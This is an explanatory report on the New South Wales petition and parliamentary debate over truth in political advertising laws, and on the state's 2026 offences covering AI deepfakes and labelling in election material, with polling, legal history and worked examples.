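# The New South Wales debate on truth in political advertising and AI deepfakes

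## The petition, the debate and what followed

A truth in political advertising law prohibits false or misleading statements of fact in election advertisements, however the advertisements are made. South Australia has had one since the mid-1980s and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) since 2020, but New South Wales (NSW) has none. On 12 November 2026 the Legislative Assembly, the lower house of the NSW Parliament, debated a petition signed by 31,537 residents calling for such a law. Neither the Labor government nor the opposition Coalition of the Liberal and National parties committed to passing one before the state election due on 13 March 2027.

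Parliament had already dealt with a smaller part of the problem in March 2026, when it created two offences that cover certain election material made with artificial intelligence. Much of the worry behind them concerns deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered videos, images or audio recordings that show a person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Deepfakes and false claims overlap only in part. A party can print a lie about a rival's tax plans on a leaflet without using AI, and a deepfake can use mockery or rumour. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute recounts in The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) that the Liberal Party in Victoria built a deepfake campaign on rumours that the Labor premier sometimes naps during the workday.

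Politicians in NSW disagree about how broad a law should be. Some want a general ban on misleading election advertisements. The government has so far preferred offences that cover only AI material, and opponents of a general ban doubt that anyone can enforce it fairly.

In June 2007 Donald Page, a National Party MP then in opposition, moved a bill to prohibit inaccurate and misleading political advertising. He began his speech, in NSW Legislative Assembly Hansard's *Parliamentary Electorates and Elections Management (Truth in Advertising) Bill 2007* (2007), by saying that the law holds businesses to a standard of honesty in their advertising but exempts political parties from it. The petitioners of 2026 made the same comparison. Page's bill did not become law.

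### How a NSW e-petition works

NSW residents can petition the Legislative Assembly online. Under the Assembly's *Consolidated Standing and Sessional Orders* (2023), the petitioner has up to 250 words to make a request and needs five supporters before the petition opens to the public. Every signatory must live in NSW, and a member of the Assembly must agree to present the petition. The petition stays open for three, twelve or twenty-four weeks. After it closes, the clerk of the House sends a copy to the responsible minister. If at least 500 people signed, the minister has 35 days to reply in writing.

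An electronic petition with 20,000 signatures, or a paper petition with 10,000, also gets a debate. The subject goes onto the Assembly's agenda automatically, for a Thursday at 4 pm, and the motion is always "That the House take note of the petition". Taking note of a petition neither accepts nor refuses its request, so the House never votes on the request itself through this procedure. No minister has to introduce a bill. The item lapses if no member rises to speak when it comes up.

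NSW Parliament's list of closed petitions includes eleven that closed between the March 2023 election and mid-May 2026 with more than the 20,000 signatures needed for a debate. Eight of those finished below 22,300, so campaigners evidently know the threshold. The other three were on random breath tests (25,083 signatures), nurses' and midwives' pay (38,432) and firearms policy (98,660). Such debates are therefore fairly regular, and getting one shows that an organised campaign found enough signatories, but not that the government is considering a change.

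### What the petitioners asked for

Michelle Millner, a NSW resident, launched the petition on 11 June 2026 with the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for truth in political advertising laws. Jacqui Scruby, the independent MP for Pittwater, sponsored it. Other supporters came from the crossbench, the members who belong to neither the government nor the official opposition. The institute's launch statement, *New push to outlaw lies in NSW politics ahead of next election* (2026), quoted three more independents, Alex Greenwich, Phil Donato and Joe McGirr, along with Kobi Shetty of the Greens. Several of them mentioned AI, although the petition's text does not.

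The petition, printed in full in Pittwater Online News' *Outlaw lies in NSW Politics Ahead of next Election* (2026), is titled "Stop Misleading Ads at Next Year's Election". It opens with the claim that publishing misleading political advertising in NSW is perfectly legal. It then cites South Australia's forty years of experience and the newer ACT law, repeats the comparison with business, and refers to Australia Institute polling that found wide public support. At the end, the signatories ask the Assembly to press the government to pass a truth law in time for the 2027 election.

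The petition had no draft bill attached. It does not define a misleading statement, set a penalty or name an enforcing body, though its reference to South Australia suggests a model. In South Australia and the ACT, the electoral commission, the independent public body that runs elections, can ask an advertiser to act on a misleading advertisement, but only a court can compel the advertiser to do so. Each state and territory has its own commission, and the Commonwealth has the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC). People who signed the petition therefore endorsed a principle and a deadline without having to choose between the designs that legislators and lawyers argue over.

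More than 7,000 people had signed the petition by about the start of July, according to The Point's *NSW's truth in politics petition is part of a long democratic tradition* (2026). NSW Parliament's *ePetitions* page showed 16,669 signatures later that month, and the final count was 31,537. Parliament's page listed the closing date as 30 August, but Browne, writing in The New Daily on 14 September, said the petition had closed the previous week (*Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?*, 2026).

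Browne also called it the fourth most popular electronic petition in the state's history. Parliament's figures are consistent with that. The petitions on firearms and on nurses' pay drew more signatures, as did one on bail and home detention, which already had 31,915 in July. Still, the 31,537 people who signed are a small and self-selected part of a state with more than eight million residents. The total is some indication of the campaign's reach but little indication of general opinion, for which the polling is better evidence.

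### The debate of 12 November

The Assembly debated the petition about two months after it closed. A queue may explain part of the delay, since the standing orders allow one petition debate each Thursday and at least two other petitions had passed 20,000 signatures over the winter.

The standing orders allow thirty minutes for these debates: five for the first speaker, five each for four other members, three for the minister to respond and two for the first speaker to reply. In practice, the House applies these rules more loosely. When the Assembly debated the firearms petition in March 2026, the independent MP Judy Hannan spoke at 5.40 pm, well after the appointed hour, "by leave", meaning that no member present objected to an extra speech. She published the speech in *Petition Debate* (Hannan, 2026). Even with a few extra speeches, there is no time to go through a bill clause by clause,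 and on 12 November the House had no bill before it.

Scruby spoke for the petition and called the arguments against a law "a bit of a cop-out", given that two other jurisdictions already had one. Michael Regan, another independent, hoped members would pass a law together at the end of the parliamentary term. For the government, the Labor minister Jenny Aitchison accepted that misleading campaigning was a real problem. She cited the practical difficulties a parliamentary committee had identified in 2024 and the AI offences the government had since introduced. Neither she nor the Coalition promised a general law.

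This account of the speeches comes from The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026). The Point is a news site published by the Australia Institute, which helped to launch the petition, and the article's choice of quotations favours the petition's supporters. The same bias would have favoured reporting a commitment from either major party, since the campaign would have had every reason to announce one, but The Point reported that there was none.

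The debate could not change the law under its rules, but it was politically useful to the campaign because it obliged a minister to state the government's position publicly four months before an election. The position was that the existing AI offences would have to suffice for now.

### The end of the sitting year

The Assembly's last scheduled sitting day before the election was 26 November, two weeks after the debate. A bill normally has to pass both the Assembly and the upper house, the Legislative Council, where the government would also have needed votes from non-government members. Two weeks is little time for that unless the major parties agree beforehand.

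In September, Browne expected the debate to be among the last things Parliament considered before the election, but he argued that a law was still possible because Victoria had overhauled its voting system in August for a November election. The NSW government was also willing to change election rules late in the term. At the end of October, it committed to restricting the size of election posters, though not to a proposed limit of six signs near each polling booth, according to The Point's *Minns Government to cap election poster sizes* (2026). Lack of time explains part of the outcome, but the government also chose which electoral changes to take up.

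One week after the debate, The Point concluded that voters appeared set to vote without a truth in political advertising law. Nothing reported since suggests that either major party changed its mind. *Roy's Roundup*, the newsletter of Roy Butler, the member for Barwon, headlined its issue on the final sitting week with regional water infrastructure and firearm laws (Butler, 2026). Polling day is a little over fifteen weeks after 26 November, and Parliament could pass a new law in that time only if the government recalled it.

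### What NSW law already prohibited

"It's perfectly legal to lie in a political ad in NSW", Browne wrote in September, and the petition opened with nearly the same words. Zali Steggall, an independent member of the federal parliament, made a similar claim about Commonwealth law in 2021 to argue for national legislation, and RMIT ABC Fact Check's *Zali Steggall says lies in political ads are legal* judged it "close to the mark". The claim is also close to the mark for NSW, but it leaves out several things that an advertiser could not lawfully do in November 2026.

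The main statute, the Electoral Act 2017 (NSW), regulates electoral material, which means anything containing matter intended to affect, or capable of affecting, an election result or a person's vote. This includes posters, leaflets, how-to-vote cards and online advertisements. Section 183, the older offence, in substance prohibits electoral material with untrue statements that are likely to mislead people in casting their votes.

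Courts have read words like these too narrowly to cover every campaign lie meant to change somebody's vote. In *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981), the High Court, Australia's highest court, held that a similar provision in federal law concerned the act of recording a vote, not the judgment a voter forms beforehand about whom to support. An offence of this kind therefore covers a leaflet that gives the wrong instructions for filling in a ballot paper, but not one that falsely accuses a party of planning a new tax, even if it changes many votes. The petitioners had the second kind of leaflet in mind, as their launch statement used a false claim about a new tax as its example.

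A candidate whose reputation suffers from a false statement can also sue for defamation, but the candidate has to bring and pay for the case, and a court will rarely decide it before polling day. Defamation law is of little use against a false claim about a policy, which may damage nobody's personal reputation.

Parliament added the two AI offences to this in March 2026. Section 189A, the NSW deepfake offence, bans AI-generated election material that shows a real person doing something they did not do. Section 189B, the NSW labelling offence, requires a statement on AI-generated election material that a reasonable person would take for a real person, event or place. An example from Tasmania that Browne describes shows the difference. A Liberal minister published an AI-generated picture of a sad child whose nativity play had supposedly been cancelled. If the child was invented, a rule like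 section 189A would not apply because the picture shows no real person, but a rule like section 189B could still require a label.

Both offences apply only in the regulated period, which runs from the issue of the writ (the formal order for the election) to 6 pm on election day. On the day of the debate, the regulated period for the March election had not yet begun.

The slogan therefore leaves out some exceptions. In NSW it is generally legal to publish a false statement of fact about a rival's policies or record, unless it misleads people about how to cast a vote, defames someone or, during the regulated period, breaks either of the two rules on AI material. In January 2027, a party can print a leaflet with a false claim about an opponent's tax plans without committing an electoral offence, and it can hand out the same leaflet on election day. If it makes a deepfake video of the opponent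 announcing the tax, publishing the video becomes unlawful once the writ is issued.

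## The case for banning misleading political advertisements

Supporters of a truth in political advertising law object to the tax leaflet because it can change votes. People vote partly on what they believe each candidate will do. If someone switches sides over a tax that nobody has proposed, their vote still counts, and they usually cannot correct the mistake until the next election. On the morning of the debate, Browne wrote in The Point that misleading advertising "deprives voters of the right to make an informed choice".

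In a 2007 speech recorded in NSW Legislative Assembly Hansard, Donald Page gave a detailed example from the state election Labor had just won. Labor had advertised that the Coalition planned to cut 29,000 public sector jobs, including nurses, police and teachers. Page said the actual policy was a hiring freeze for back-office staff in Sydney, with the savings going to more front-line workers. He also accused Labor of putting quotation marks around paragraphs from two newspaper stories, as if the Coalition leader, Peter Debnam, had spoken the words. Page belonged to the losing side and gave only its account, but anyone could have checked whether Debnam said those words. The claim about jobs is harder to judge because a hiring freeze reduces staff numbers as people leave, so Labor could have defended "cut" as a fair description.

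False claims can also do harm when few people believe them. The Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising Interim Report* (2024) gives two purposes for these laws, which are to limit the manipulation of individual voters and to keep campaign debate from veering into irrelevant matters. A party that spends a week denying an invented tax has less time to explain its real policies, which hurts every voter. Jacqui Scruby made a similar point when the petition opened, in a statement the Australia Institute published. She said campaigns should be "a contest of ideas" and objected to "rage bait, scare tactics and misleading claims". A truth law would deal only with the misleading claims, because an advertisement can frighten or enrage people without containing a false statement of fact.

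Other crossbenchers were more concerned about trust. Phil Donato asked how anyone could trust a candidate or party that deliberately spreads lies, and Joe McGirr said that honesty and integrity were essential to democracy. Michael Regan called the proposal common sense. *Pressure grows for truth in political advertising laws ahead of NSW election* (George, 2026) quotes him as saying that it "should get universal support" unless the major parties had something to hide. That is unfair to opponents who dislike lies but doubt that anyone can judge political claims impartially. At the launch, none of these MPs cited evidence that a law would raise public trust.

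It is hard to say how many misleading advertisements voters see. YouGov (2025) asked 1,500 voters in the last days of the 2025 federal campaign how often they had come across political ads they knew to be misleading. About half of the 435 NSW respondents said at least weekly, and 39% said daily. These answers measure suspicion better than deception, since a person who knows that an advertisement is misleading has not been deceived by it. They also vary with party loyalty, with 64% of Coalition voters saying at least weekly, compared with 48% of Labor voters. The ADM+S Centre's *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media* offers some independent support. It describes many of the messages in the campaign's social media advertising as misleading or deliberately taken out of context, and recommends a national law against misleading factual claims.

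### The comparison with business

The petitioners' most familiar argument is that the law bars businesses from misleading their customers but lets parties mislead voters. Zali Steggall made the same comparison in federal parliament in June 2026. She said Australians have long been protected from being "scammed out of their money", but the law lets political advertisers scam them as voters (reported in George 2026, *'Without these laws, our democracy is broken'*). In *Misleading and false election ads are legal in Australia* (2024), the legal academic Yee-Fui Ng extended the comparison to shareholders and argued that electors deserve at least as much protection because they decide who runs the country.

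In 2022, the Federal Court ordered Samsung's Australian company to pay $14 million over advertisements that exaggerated the water resistance of some Galaxy phones. But no regulator could seek a penalty when a Labor politician's advertisement during that year's federal election campaign claimed without foundation that the Liberals would put pensioners on the cashless debit card, a welfare card that restricts what its holder can buy.

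The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct "in trade or commerce". The High Court held in *Concrete Constructions v Nelson* (1990) that those words cover only conduct that itself has a trading or commercial character. A political party buys its advertising commercially, but asking for votes is not normally trade. Where the law applies, a business can break it without intending to mislead anyone. A buyer who loses money as a result can sue for the loss, and a court can order a refund or stop the advertisement.

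A misled voter could not use most of these remedies even if the law covered politics. Nobody can put a monetary value on a vote cast for the wrong reason. Because the ballot is secret, a voter would struggle to prove how they voted, let alone that a particular leaflet decided it. The consequences also affect people who ignored the leaflet or voted the other way. The main practical use of the South Australian law, which the petitioners take as their model, is to get an advertisement withdrawn or corrected while people are still making up their minds. It does not compensate voters. Its closest equivalent in consumer law is therefore a court order that stops an advertisement, and the case for such an order is arguably stronger in politics because a misled voter cannot get their vote back.

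The petitioners overstate the comparison when they ask for "the same standard". Consumer law covers much more than false statements of fact. It can cover a half-truth or an opinion that the speaker does not hold, and it treats a prediction as misleading if the business had no reasonable grounds for it. If Parliament applied that rule to elections, a court might have to decide whether a party had reasonable grounds for promising to build a hospital in four years. The petitioners do not want this. As Browne told readers of The New Daily, the South Australian and ACT laws do not cover statements of opinion.

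There are also reasons to treat political speech differently from commercial speech. The High Court has found in Australia's Constitution an implied freedom of political communication, which limits laws that burden such communication. Commercial advertising as such has no equivalent protection. Members of parliament write the rules, and every one of them has a stake in which party's advertisements a regulator takes down, whereas a government seldom cares which brand of phone sells best. An election law therefore needs narrower wording and a more independent enforcer than a law for shops, but these differences do not show that voters deserve less protection than shoppers.

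Supporters can still firmly conclude from the comparison that institutions already decide whether advertisements are true. In *When it comes to truth in political advertising, NSW can do better*, Browne (2026) uses a wider set of examples to answer politicians who ask how a law can define truth. Witnesses before the NSW Parliament must swear or affirm that they will tell the truth, and Parliament can fine or jail them if they lie. The law also punishes lies in court and allows people to sue over defamatory ones. Browne argues that politicians cannot treat truth as too hard to define in their own advertisements while they demand it from everybody else.

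The comparison with perjury answers the philosophical objection well but helps less with the practical one. To prove perjury, the crime of lying under oath, prosecutors must show that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it was true. Courts also have months to hear evidence, while a complaint about an election advertisement is of little use to voters unless someone resolves it within days.

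### Existing laws and the effect of AI

Scruby aimed her "cop-out" remark in the debate at doubts like these. "It really shows that we are not being brave", she told the Assembly, according to The Point. The example of South Australia and the ACT is strong evidence that a parliament can draft a truth law and that an electoral commission can administer one. It is weaker evidence that such a law makes campaigns more honest, because that depends on the law's results.

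Supporters argue that AI has made the matter urgent. Browne noted in The Point in July that the last state election, in March 2023, took place only months after the release of ChatGPT. NSW has therefore not yet held a state election since it became possible for any campaigner to produce a convincing fake video cheaply. In their statements for the petition, Alex Greenwich said misinformation was spreading widely, "including through AI", and Donato said the rise of AI made accurate political advertising more important. Kobi Shetty warned that people "simply don't know what to believe". Regan told the Assembly in November that it had never been easier to create and spread convincing political misinformation.

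The government also cites AI, but in support of its narrower offences. The petitioners reply that a ban on false statements of fact would apply to a lie however a campaigner made it. AI can also write a hundred versions of a false leaflet without depicting anybody, and neither of the March 2026 offences would normally cover such text. Jenny Aitchison, speaking for the government, made a point that gives the petitioners some support. She told the Assembly that people did not need "a camera or a video" to make the truth look different. She said she had been the target of push polling in 2023, in which campaigners pose as pollsters and ask misleading questions to turn voters against a candidate.

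An advertising law would do less to address other parts of the AI problem. In the 2025 federal campaign, a deepfake of the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, circulated on the Chinese app RedNote. A regulator can ask a party to withdraw an advertisement, but it has little power over an anonymous account on a foreign platform. Shetty's worry that people no longer know what to believe applies to a lot of material like this.

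### What the polls measured

The campaign's headline figure was that 89% of NSW residents support a truth in political advertising law. It comes from a national online survey of 1,089 eligible voters, which YouGov conducted for the Australia Institute from 8 to 10 April 2025. The institute's *Polling* (2025) shows that YouGov asked whether people would support or oppose laws making it illegal for parties and candidates to publish "inaccurate and misleading" ads. Nationally, 89% were in favour, including 93% of Labor voters, 92% of One Nation voters, 88% of Coalition voters, 87% of Greens voters and 79% of those who preferred other parties or candidates.

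The figure for NSW was also 89%, but the sample was smaller. If the state had its usual share of respondents, a little under a third, about 340 people answered there and the margin of error would be closer to six points than the national 3.3. The majority is still far too large for sampling error to explain.

Two more recent publications report lower support. *The State of Australia's Democracy*, released in March 2026 by Democracy Counts, a campaign backed by the non-profit McKinnon, uses a 2025 Essential Research survey. The survey asked about legislation that would require political advertisements "to meet standards of truthfulness". AAP's *Australians back trust reforms to fix broken politics* reports a survey that Essential conducted for the Australian Democracy Network in May 2026, which asked about laws requiring accurate and truthful claims in political advertising. All three sponsors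 campaign for such reforms.

| Sponsor | Pollster and date | Sample | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Institute | YouGov, April 2025 | 1,089 | 89% | 5% | 7% |
| McKinnon | Essential, 2025 | 4,057 | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| Australian Democracy Network | Essential, May 2026 | Over 1,000 | 70% | 7% | 23% |

Opposition barely changes across the three surveys, and the share who strongly support a law is similar in the first two, at 64% and 61%. Part of the gap in overall support probably comes from the answer options, since McKinnon's survey let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, while the institute's offered only support, opposition or "don't know". The fall to 70% is harder to explain and may reflect the wording or a real change in opinion. It is reasonable to conclude that a large majority favours a law, though some only mildly, and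 that very few people oppose it.

The questions did not cover who would judge the advertisements, what the penalty would be or how the law would treat opinion, which are the points on which members of parliament disagree. In another question in the McKinnon survey, Essential asked about a government agency with the power to track and remove foreign interference and disinformation campaigns from social media. Support was 67%, compared with 81% for truthful advertisements, and opposition was 12%, compared with 5%. The two proposals differ in other ways, so the drop in support cannot be attributed to the agency alone, but it suggests that people may be more cautious about a specific power than about a principle.

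Supporters also disagree on who should enforce a truth law. The Australia Institute's *Electoral Amendment Bill 2024*, a submission to the Tasmanian Parliament, left the choice of administrator to legislators and approved of laws under which only a court can compel a retraction. Steggall's 2026 bill would create an independent standards board that could itself order corrections and removals. AAP's *Let voters be the judge on election lies* reported that the AEC's acting commissioner, Jeff Pope, told a federal parliamentary hearing that the commission's officials did not want to be the "arbiters of truth". A respondent who strongly supports a truth law could reject any one of these arrangements.

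An older poll suggests that partisan experience also affects the answers. After the 2016 federal election, The Australia Institute asked 2,875 voters about fining parties for false advertising "in the same way companies are". Nearly 88% were in favour, according to the institute's *Truth in Political Advertising*. The institute's *Our research* puts support at 94% among Coalition voters and 78% among Labor voters. Labor had just campaigned on a disputed claim that the Coalition would privatise Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. By April 2025, Labor voters were slightly more supportive than Coalition voters.

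### Earlier attempts in NSW

Page's bill also came from the side that had just lost the election. He introduced it three months after the election with the disputed job-cuts advertisements and based it on South Australia's law. Under the bill, authorising or permitting an electoral advertisement containing a statement of fact that was "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent" would have been an offence. The bill, NSW Parliament's *Parliamentary Electorates and Elections Amendment (Truth in Advertising) Bill 2007* (2007), set maximum fines of $11,000 for an individual and $110,000 for a corporate body, and covered both local and state elections.

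Under the bill, the Electoral Commissioner would have decided whether an advertisement broke the rule. The commissioner could then have asked the advertiser to withdraw it, publish a retraction, or both, and could have asked a court to fine an advertiser who refused. People who had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known it was false would have had a defence. Page's bill specified the penalties and enforcement that the 2026 petition left open, and it would have given the commissioner the role of "judge" that the AEC now says it does not want.

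Labor held a majority in the Assembly, and the bill never became law. Another opposition proposal from the same winter, Barry O'Farrell's bill for independent scrutiny of government advertising, did reach a vote, but the Assembly rejected it on 18 October 2007 (NSW Parliament, *Government Publicity Control Bill 2007*, 2007).

O'Farrell became premier in 2011 and made Page a minister. The Coalition then governed for twelve years without enacting the rule that Page had called essential to honest elections. Labor has not passed such a law either since returning to office in 2023, although the NSW parliament's electoral matters committee, which reviews election law, has considered the question twice in that time.

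This history helps explain why the crossbench leads the present campaign. Browne points to the ACT, where Labor, Liberal and Greens members voted unanimously for a truth law in 2020, but only after the Greens crossbencher Caroline Le Couteur pushed it to a vote. He argued in June that the NSW Labor government could get enough votes to pass a law if it wanted one, and Shetty said the Greens were ready to work with it. The crossbench could offer votes, but it needed at least one major party to accept limits on its own advertising shortly before an election.

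## The government's approach: offences aimed at AI-generated material

The Labor government agreed with the petitioners that misleading campaigning is a problem, but chose to legislate against one form of it. Its position is, in effect, that NSW can enforce a narrow rule on AI material at the March election but cannot yet enforce a general ban. Jenny Aitchison defended this position on practical grounds in the November debate.

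Under a general ban, an official judging Labor's 2007 advertisement about 29,000 public sector jobs would have to work out what the Coalition's policy was, whether a hiring freeze amounts to a cut, and whether the advertisement stated a fact or made a prediction. If Labor had instead published a deepfake of Peter Debnam announcing the cuts, the official would mainly need to know whether Debnam had ever made that announcement. Debnam could answer that himself, and reporters who followed him could back him up. A realistic video of somebody speaking implies that the speech took place, so the official would not need to decide whether the video stated a fact or an opinion.

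Aitchison gave the government's reasons for the bill when she introduced it on 17 March 2026. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a parliamentary research service paper by Roth and Gotsis (2026), quotes her as saying that people could use AI misinformation "to manipulate public opinion or unfairly target specific groups of voters". She said everyone had seen deepfakes that misled the public about what a politician or other public figure had said or done. She also noted that South Australia had introduced similar offences.

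The South Australian precedent gives the government less support than it seems to. South Australia added its deepfake offence in 2024 to a truth in political advertising law that it had applied for decades, while NSW adopted its offence without such a law. A South Australian campaign that avoids the deepfake offence by hiring an actor or printing a leaflet must still comply with the older law.

Aitchison gave a second reason on 25 March, while rejecting an opposition amendment that would have added a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. She told the Assembly that any scheme to regulate electoral material "must be carefully limited and proportionate" so that it does not suppress robust debate, satire, parody or legitimate opinion. She said the bill met that standard, but this is hard to accept for satire, because the deepfake offence exempts satire and parody only in cartoon form.

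The two offences were one of 101 amendments to the Electoral Act in NSW Parliament's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026* (2026), which dealt mostly with matters such as nominations, postal voting and party registration. According to NSW Parliament's record, the Assembly passed the bill on 25 March, eight days after its introduction, and the Legislative Council took it through every stage the next day without amendment. It received assent on 7 April as Act No 6 of 2026, and the offences took effect that day.

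The Labor MP Nathan Hagarty (2026) told the Assembly, in a speech titled *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026*, that the bill's primary purpose was to strengthen integrity, participation and confidence in elections. The bill also had support outside the government. Cate Faehrmann (2026) backed it for the Greens in the Council, in a speech of the same title. The Greens also want a general truth law, so at least some members who supported the AI offences regarded them as a first step.

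### Section 189A, the deepfake offence

Section 189A applies to anyone who prints, publishes, distributes or publicly displays certain "digitally generated electoral material" during the regulated period. The material must show a "simulated person" doing something the real person never did, and a prosecutor has to prove every part of that description.

The first part requires the material to include video, images or sound that AI has "generated substantially" or "modified or altered significantly". The section defines none of these words. A picture made by typing a prompt into an image generator clearly qualifies, and a photograph that a phone has automatically brightened presumably does not. Using AI to remove one person from a group photograph might or might not qualify, because the edit may change only a small part of the image but greatly alter its meaning.

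Proving that a campaigner used AI may also be difficult. In April 2026, Roth and Gotsis searched the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, an international collection run by a university and private partners. They counted 2,201 deepfakes and excluded another 135 items that could have been either deepfakes or "cheapfakes", which people make with ordinary editing tools. A prosecutor who could not resolve the same doubt about a video would have no case under section 189A, however damaging the video was.

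A simulated person either "purports to be" a particular real person or looks or sounds so much like one that a reasonable person would think it likely to be them. Under the first test, a crude likeness with a candidate's name underneath counts. The real person need not be a politician, so the definition would cover an AI video of a well-known footballer endorsing a party, but not one of an invented voter.

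The real person must also not have performed the act. A court would very probably treat speaking as an act, although the section does not mention speech. The section covers audio, and a voice recording rarely depicts anything but speech. Aitchison also described the problem as false impressions of what people "said or did".

A deepfake of a disputed event is harder to prosecute than one of an invented event. Suppose a politician promised a tax rise at an unrecorded private dinner, and a rival uses AI to recreate the promise accurately. Section 189A should not apply, because the politician did make the promise. But she would be an obvious witness on whether she made it, and she has a strong reason to deny doing so. Roth and Gotsis discuss a related problem, that a politician can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake once the public knows about deepfakes. The academics Bobby Chesney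 and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend".

None of these elements requires a prosecutor to prove that the material misled anyone, that its maker meant it to, or that its political message was false. They do require that the depicted act never happened. For example, if a minister decided to close a hospital, an AI video of her padlocking its doors would make an accurate point about her record. Publishing the video in the regulated period would still be an offence if she never padlocked the doors.

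Roth and Gotsis cite a 2025 analysis of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, which found that 78.3% tried to influence people through means such as humour and emotion, without depending on deception. The sample is small and American, and the subjects of some flattering deepfakes might have consented to them. If NSW campaigners use AI in a similar way, section 189A could apply more often to mockery and flattery than to deceptive material.

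Parliament could have drafted the offence in section 189A differently. In a 2021 article that Roth and Gotsis summarise, the legal scholar Andrew Ray proposed an offence limited to altered images containing a materially inaccurate or misleading statement about electoral matters, with a defence for satire that the publisher identified as altered. That version would protect more legitimate speech, but it would be harder to apply than section 189A, largely because it would require deciding what counts as misleading, a question the government wanted to avoid.

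#### Exclusions and defences

The definition of digitally generated material excludes "a cartoon or animated drawing". Newspaper-style caricature is therefore exempt even if AI draws it, but a photorealistic joke is not. A court may have to decide whether a polished computer animation is exempt.

The government can exclude other kinds of material by regulation. Aitchison told the Assembly in March that it had no plans to do so but wanted the option because AI was changing quickly. The Act bars the minister from recommending new exclusions from 1 October in the year before a general election until election day. This prevents a government from exempting its own campaign methods at the last minute, but if the offence turns out to be too broad, the government cannot narrow it by regulation before March 2027.

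Written consent from the person depicted is a defence, which the defendant has to establish. Consent does not count if the person is under 17, has a cognitive impairment, or gave it under duress or because they were deceived. The defence allows a candidate to publish an AI version of herself giving a speech in a language she does not speak, or to approve a video of herself filling sandbags at a flood she never visited. The consent rule protects only the person depicted, so voters have to rely on the separate labelling rule.

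The other defence is for people who took no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the rule. A printer or a volunteer delivering leaflets might use it. Someone who reposts an obviously fake video of the premier as a joke probably could not, because the defence requires both conditions.

Section 189A extends beyond parties, candidates and paid advertising. The definition of electoral material in NSW Parliament's *Electoral Act 2017 No 66* (2017) is broad enough to include a social media post, so an ordinary voter who shares an AI joke about a candidate during the final fortnight could be committing an offence. Section 189A itself has no exception for a news outlet that shows a deepfake to debunk it. Prosecutions in such cases seem unlikely, but that depends on the authorities exercising restraint.

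### Section 189B, the labelling offence

Section 189B uses the same definition of digitally generated material, including the exclusion for cartoons. It applies to material showing a digitally created person, event or place that a reasonable person would take to be real. Anyone who publishes such material in the regulated period must include a statement that it is digitally generated electoral material. The statement must be written for an image, spoken for an audio recording, and both written and spoken for a video.

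The reasonable-person test keeps the rule from covering every use of AI in campaign design. The explanatory note that NSW Parliament published with the first version of the bill describes a label for digitally generated electoral material in general, but the text that the Assembly passed is narrower. A party can put an AI-generated dragon on its leaflet without a label because a reasonable person would not think it was real, but it needs a label for an AI-generated image of a hospital ward with patients on the floor.

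The section sets no minimum size for the written statement and no minimum length for the spoken one, although regulations can specify how campaigns must present them. Without such regulations, a campaign could try to comply with a line of small print and a hurried sentence at the end of a video.

Consent is not a defence under section 189B. The candidate in the sandbag video can avoid breaching section 189A by agreeing to the video in writing, but she must still label it if a reasonable person would think the scene was real. The only defence in section 189B is for people who had no part in the content and could not reasonably have known of the breach.

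A label tells viewers how a campaign made an ad, but they may still believe the ad's claim. If an AI-generated nurse says that a candidate plans to close the local hospital, the party has to disclose that the nurse is artificial but does not have to correct the claim about the hospital. A truth in political advertising law would apply to the false claim but would not require the party to disclose that it had used AI.

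### When the offences apply

Roth and Gotsis write that the offences apply in the "election period", but the bill that both houses passed uses "regulated period", a term the Electoral Act has defined since 2017. Both terms cover the same dates, starting with the issue of the writ.

The start date for 2027 depends on a political decision. The election would normally fall on 27 March, during the Easter weekend, so the NSW Government said it intended to ask the Governor to dissolve the Assembly early so that the vote could be held on 13 March. After an early dissolution, the writs must be issued within four clear days of the official notice.

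If the 2027 election follows the 2023 timetable, the writs are likely to be issued on or about Monday 22 February. In 2023, according to IndyNR's *There's an election in the wind*, nominations opened on Monday 27 February and the writs followed a week later, on 6 March. For 2027, Parliament has provided for nominations to open on Monday 15 February. Writs issued on 22 February would make the regulated period 20 days long, counting the first and last days. An earlier dissolution would bring the offences into force sooner.

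Twenty days would cover all of early voting, which began a week before polling day in 2023, but would leave out most of the campaign. Under the same Act, the campaign spending limits for this election began on 1 October 2026 and run for 164 days. Parliament has therefore treated campaigning as serious enough to regulate since October, but the AI offences will cover only about an eighth of that time.

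The short period has some justification. If a false video is released in January, the target has weeks to deny it and journalists have weeks to investigate, whereas one released two days before the vote may go unanswered. A shorter ban also restricts less political speech. However, people can form a lasting impression of a candidate in January, and neither section requires anyone to correct that impression later.

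### One false claim in several forms

An invented example shows how much the application of the offences can depend on timing and technique. Helen Marsh is an independent candidate in a country electorate, and a rival campaign wants voters to believe, falsely, that she plans to close the local hospital. The table assumes that the regulated period starts on 22 February and that Marsh has not consented to anything.

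| What the rival campaign publishes | Section 189A (deepfake) | Section 189B (label) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI video of Marsh announcing the closure, shown only in January | No offence | No offence |
| The same video on 3 March, without a label | Offence | Probably an offence |
| The same video on 3 March, with a written and spoken label | Offence | No offence |
| Video of a human actor playing Marsh, made without AI, on 3 March | No offence | No offence |
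| AI-drawn cartoon of Marsh padlocking the hospital, on 3 March | No offence | No offence |
| Photorealistic AI video of Marsh flattening the hospital with a giant teapot, on 3 March | Offence | Probably no offence |
| AI video of an invented nurse repeating the claim, unlabelled, on 3 March | No offence | Offence |
| The same nurse, with a written and spoken label, on 3 March | No offence | No offence |
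| Leaflet stating the claim in words alone, on 3 March | No offence | No offence |

The teapot video is the least deceptive item on the list, but it is one of only three that break section 189A. Nobody would believe the scene, but the video still breaks the section because it purports to show Marsh doing something she did not do. A label would not help the campaign, because the section has no defence for material that discloses its origin.

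Neither offence would apply if the campaign used an actor to impersonate Marsh without using AI, though with good make-up and a shaky camera the actor might fool as many voters as an AI video. If the campaign then used AI to put Marsh's face or voice onto the actor, it would have altered the material significantly and section 189A would apply, even if the two videos looked identical to a voter.

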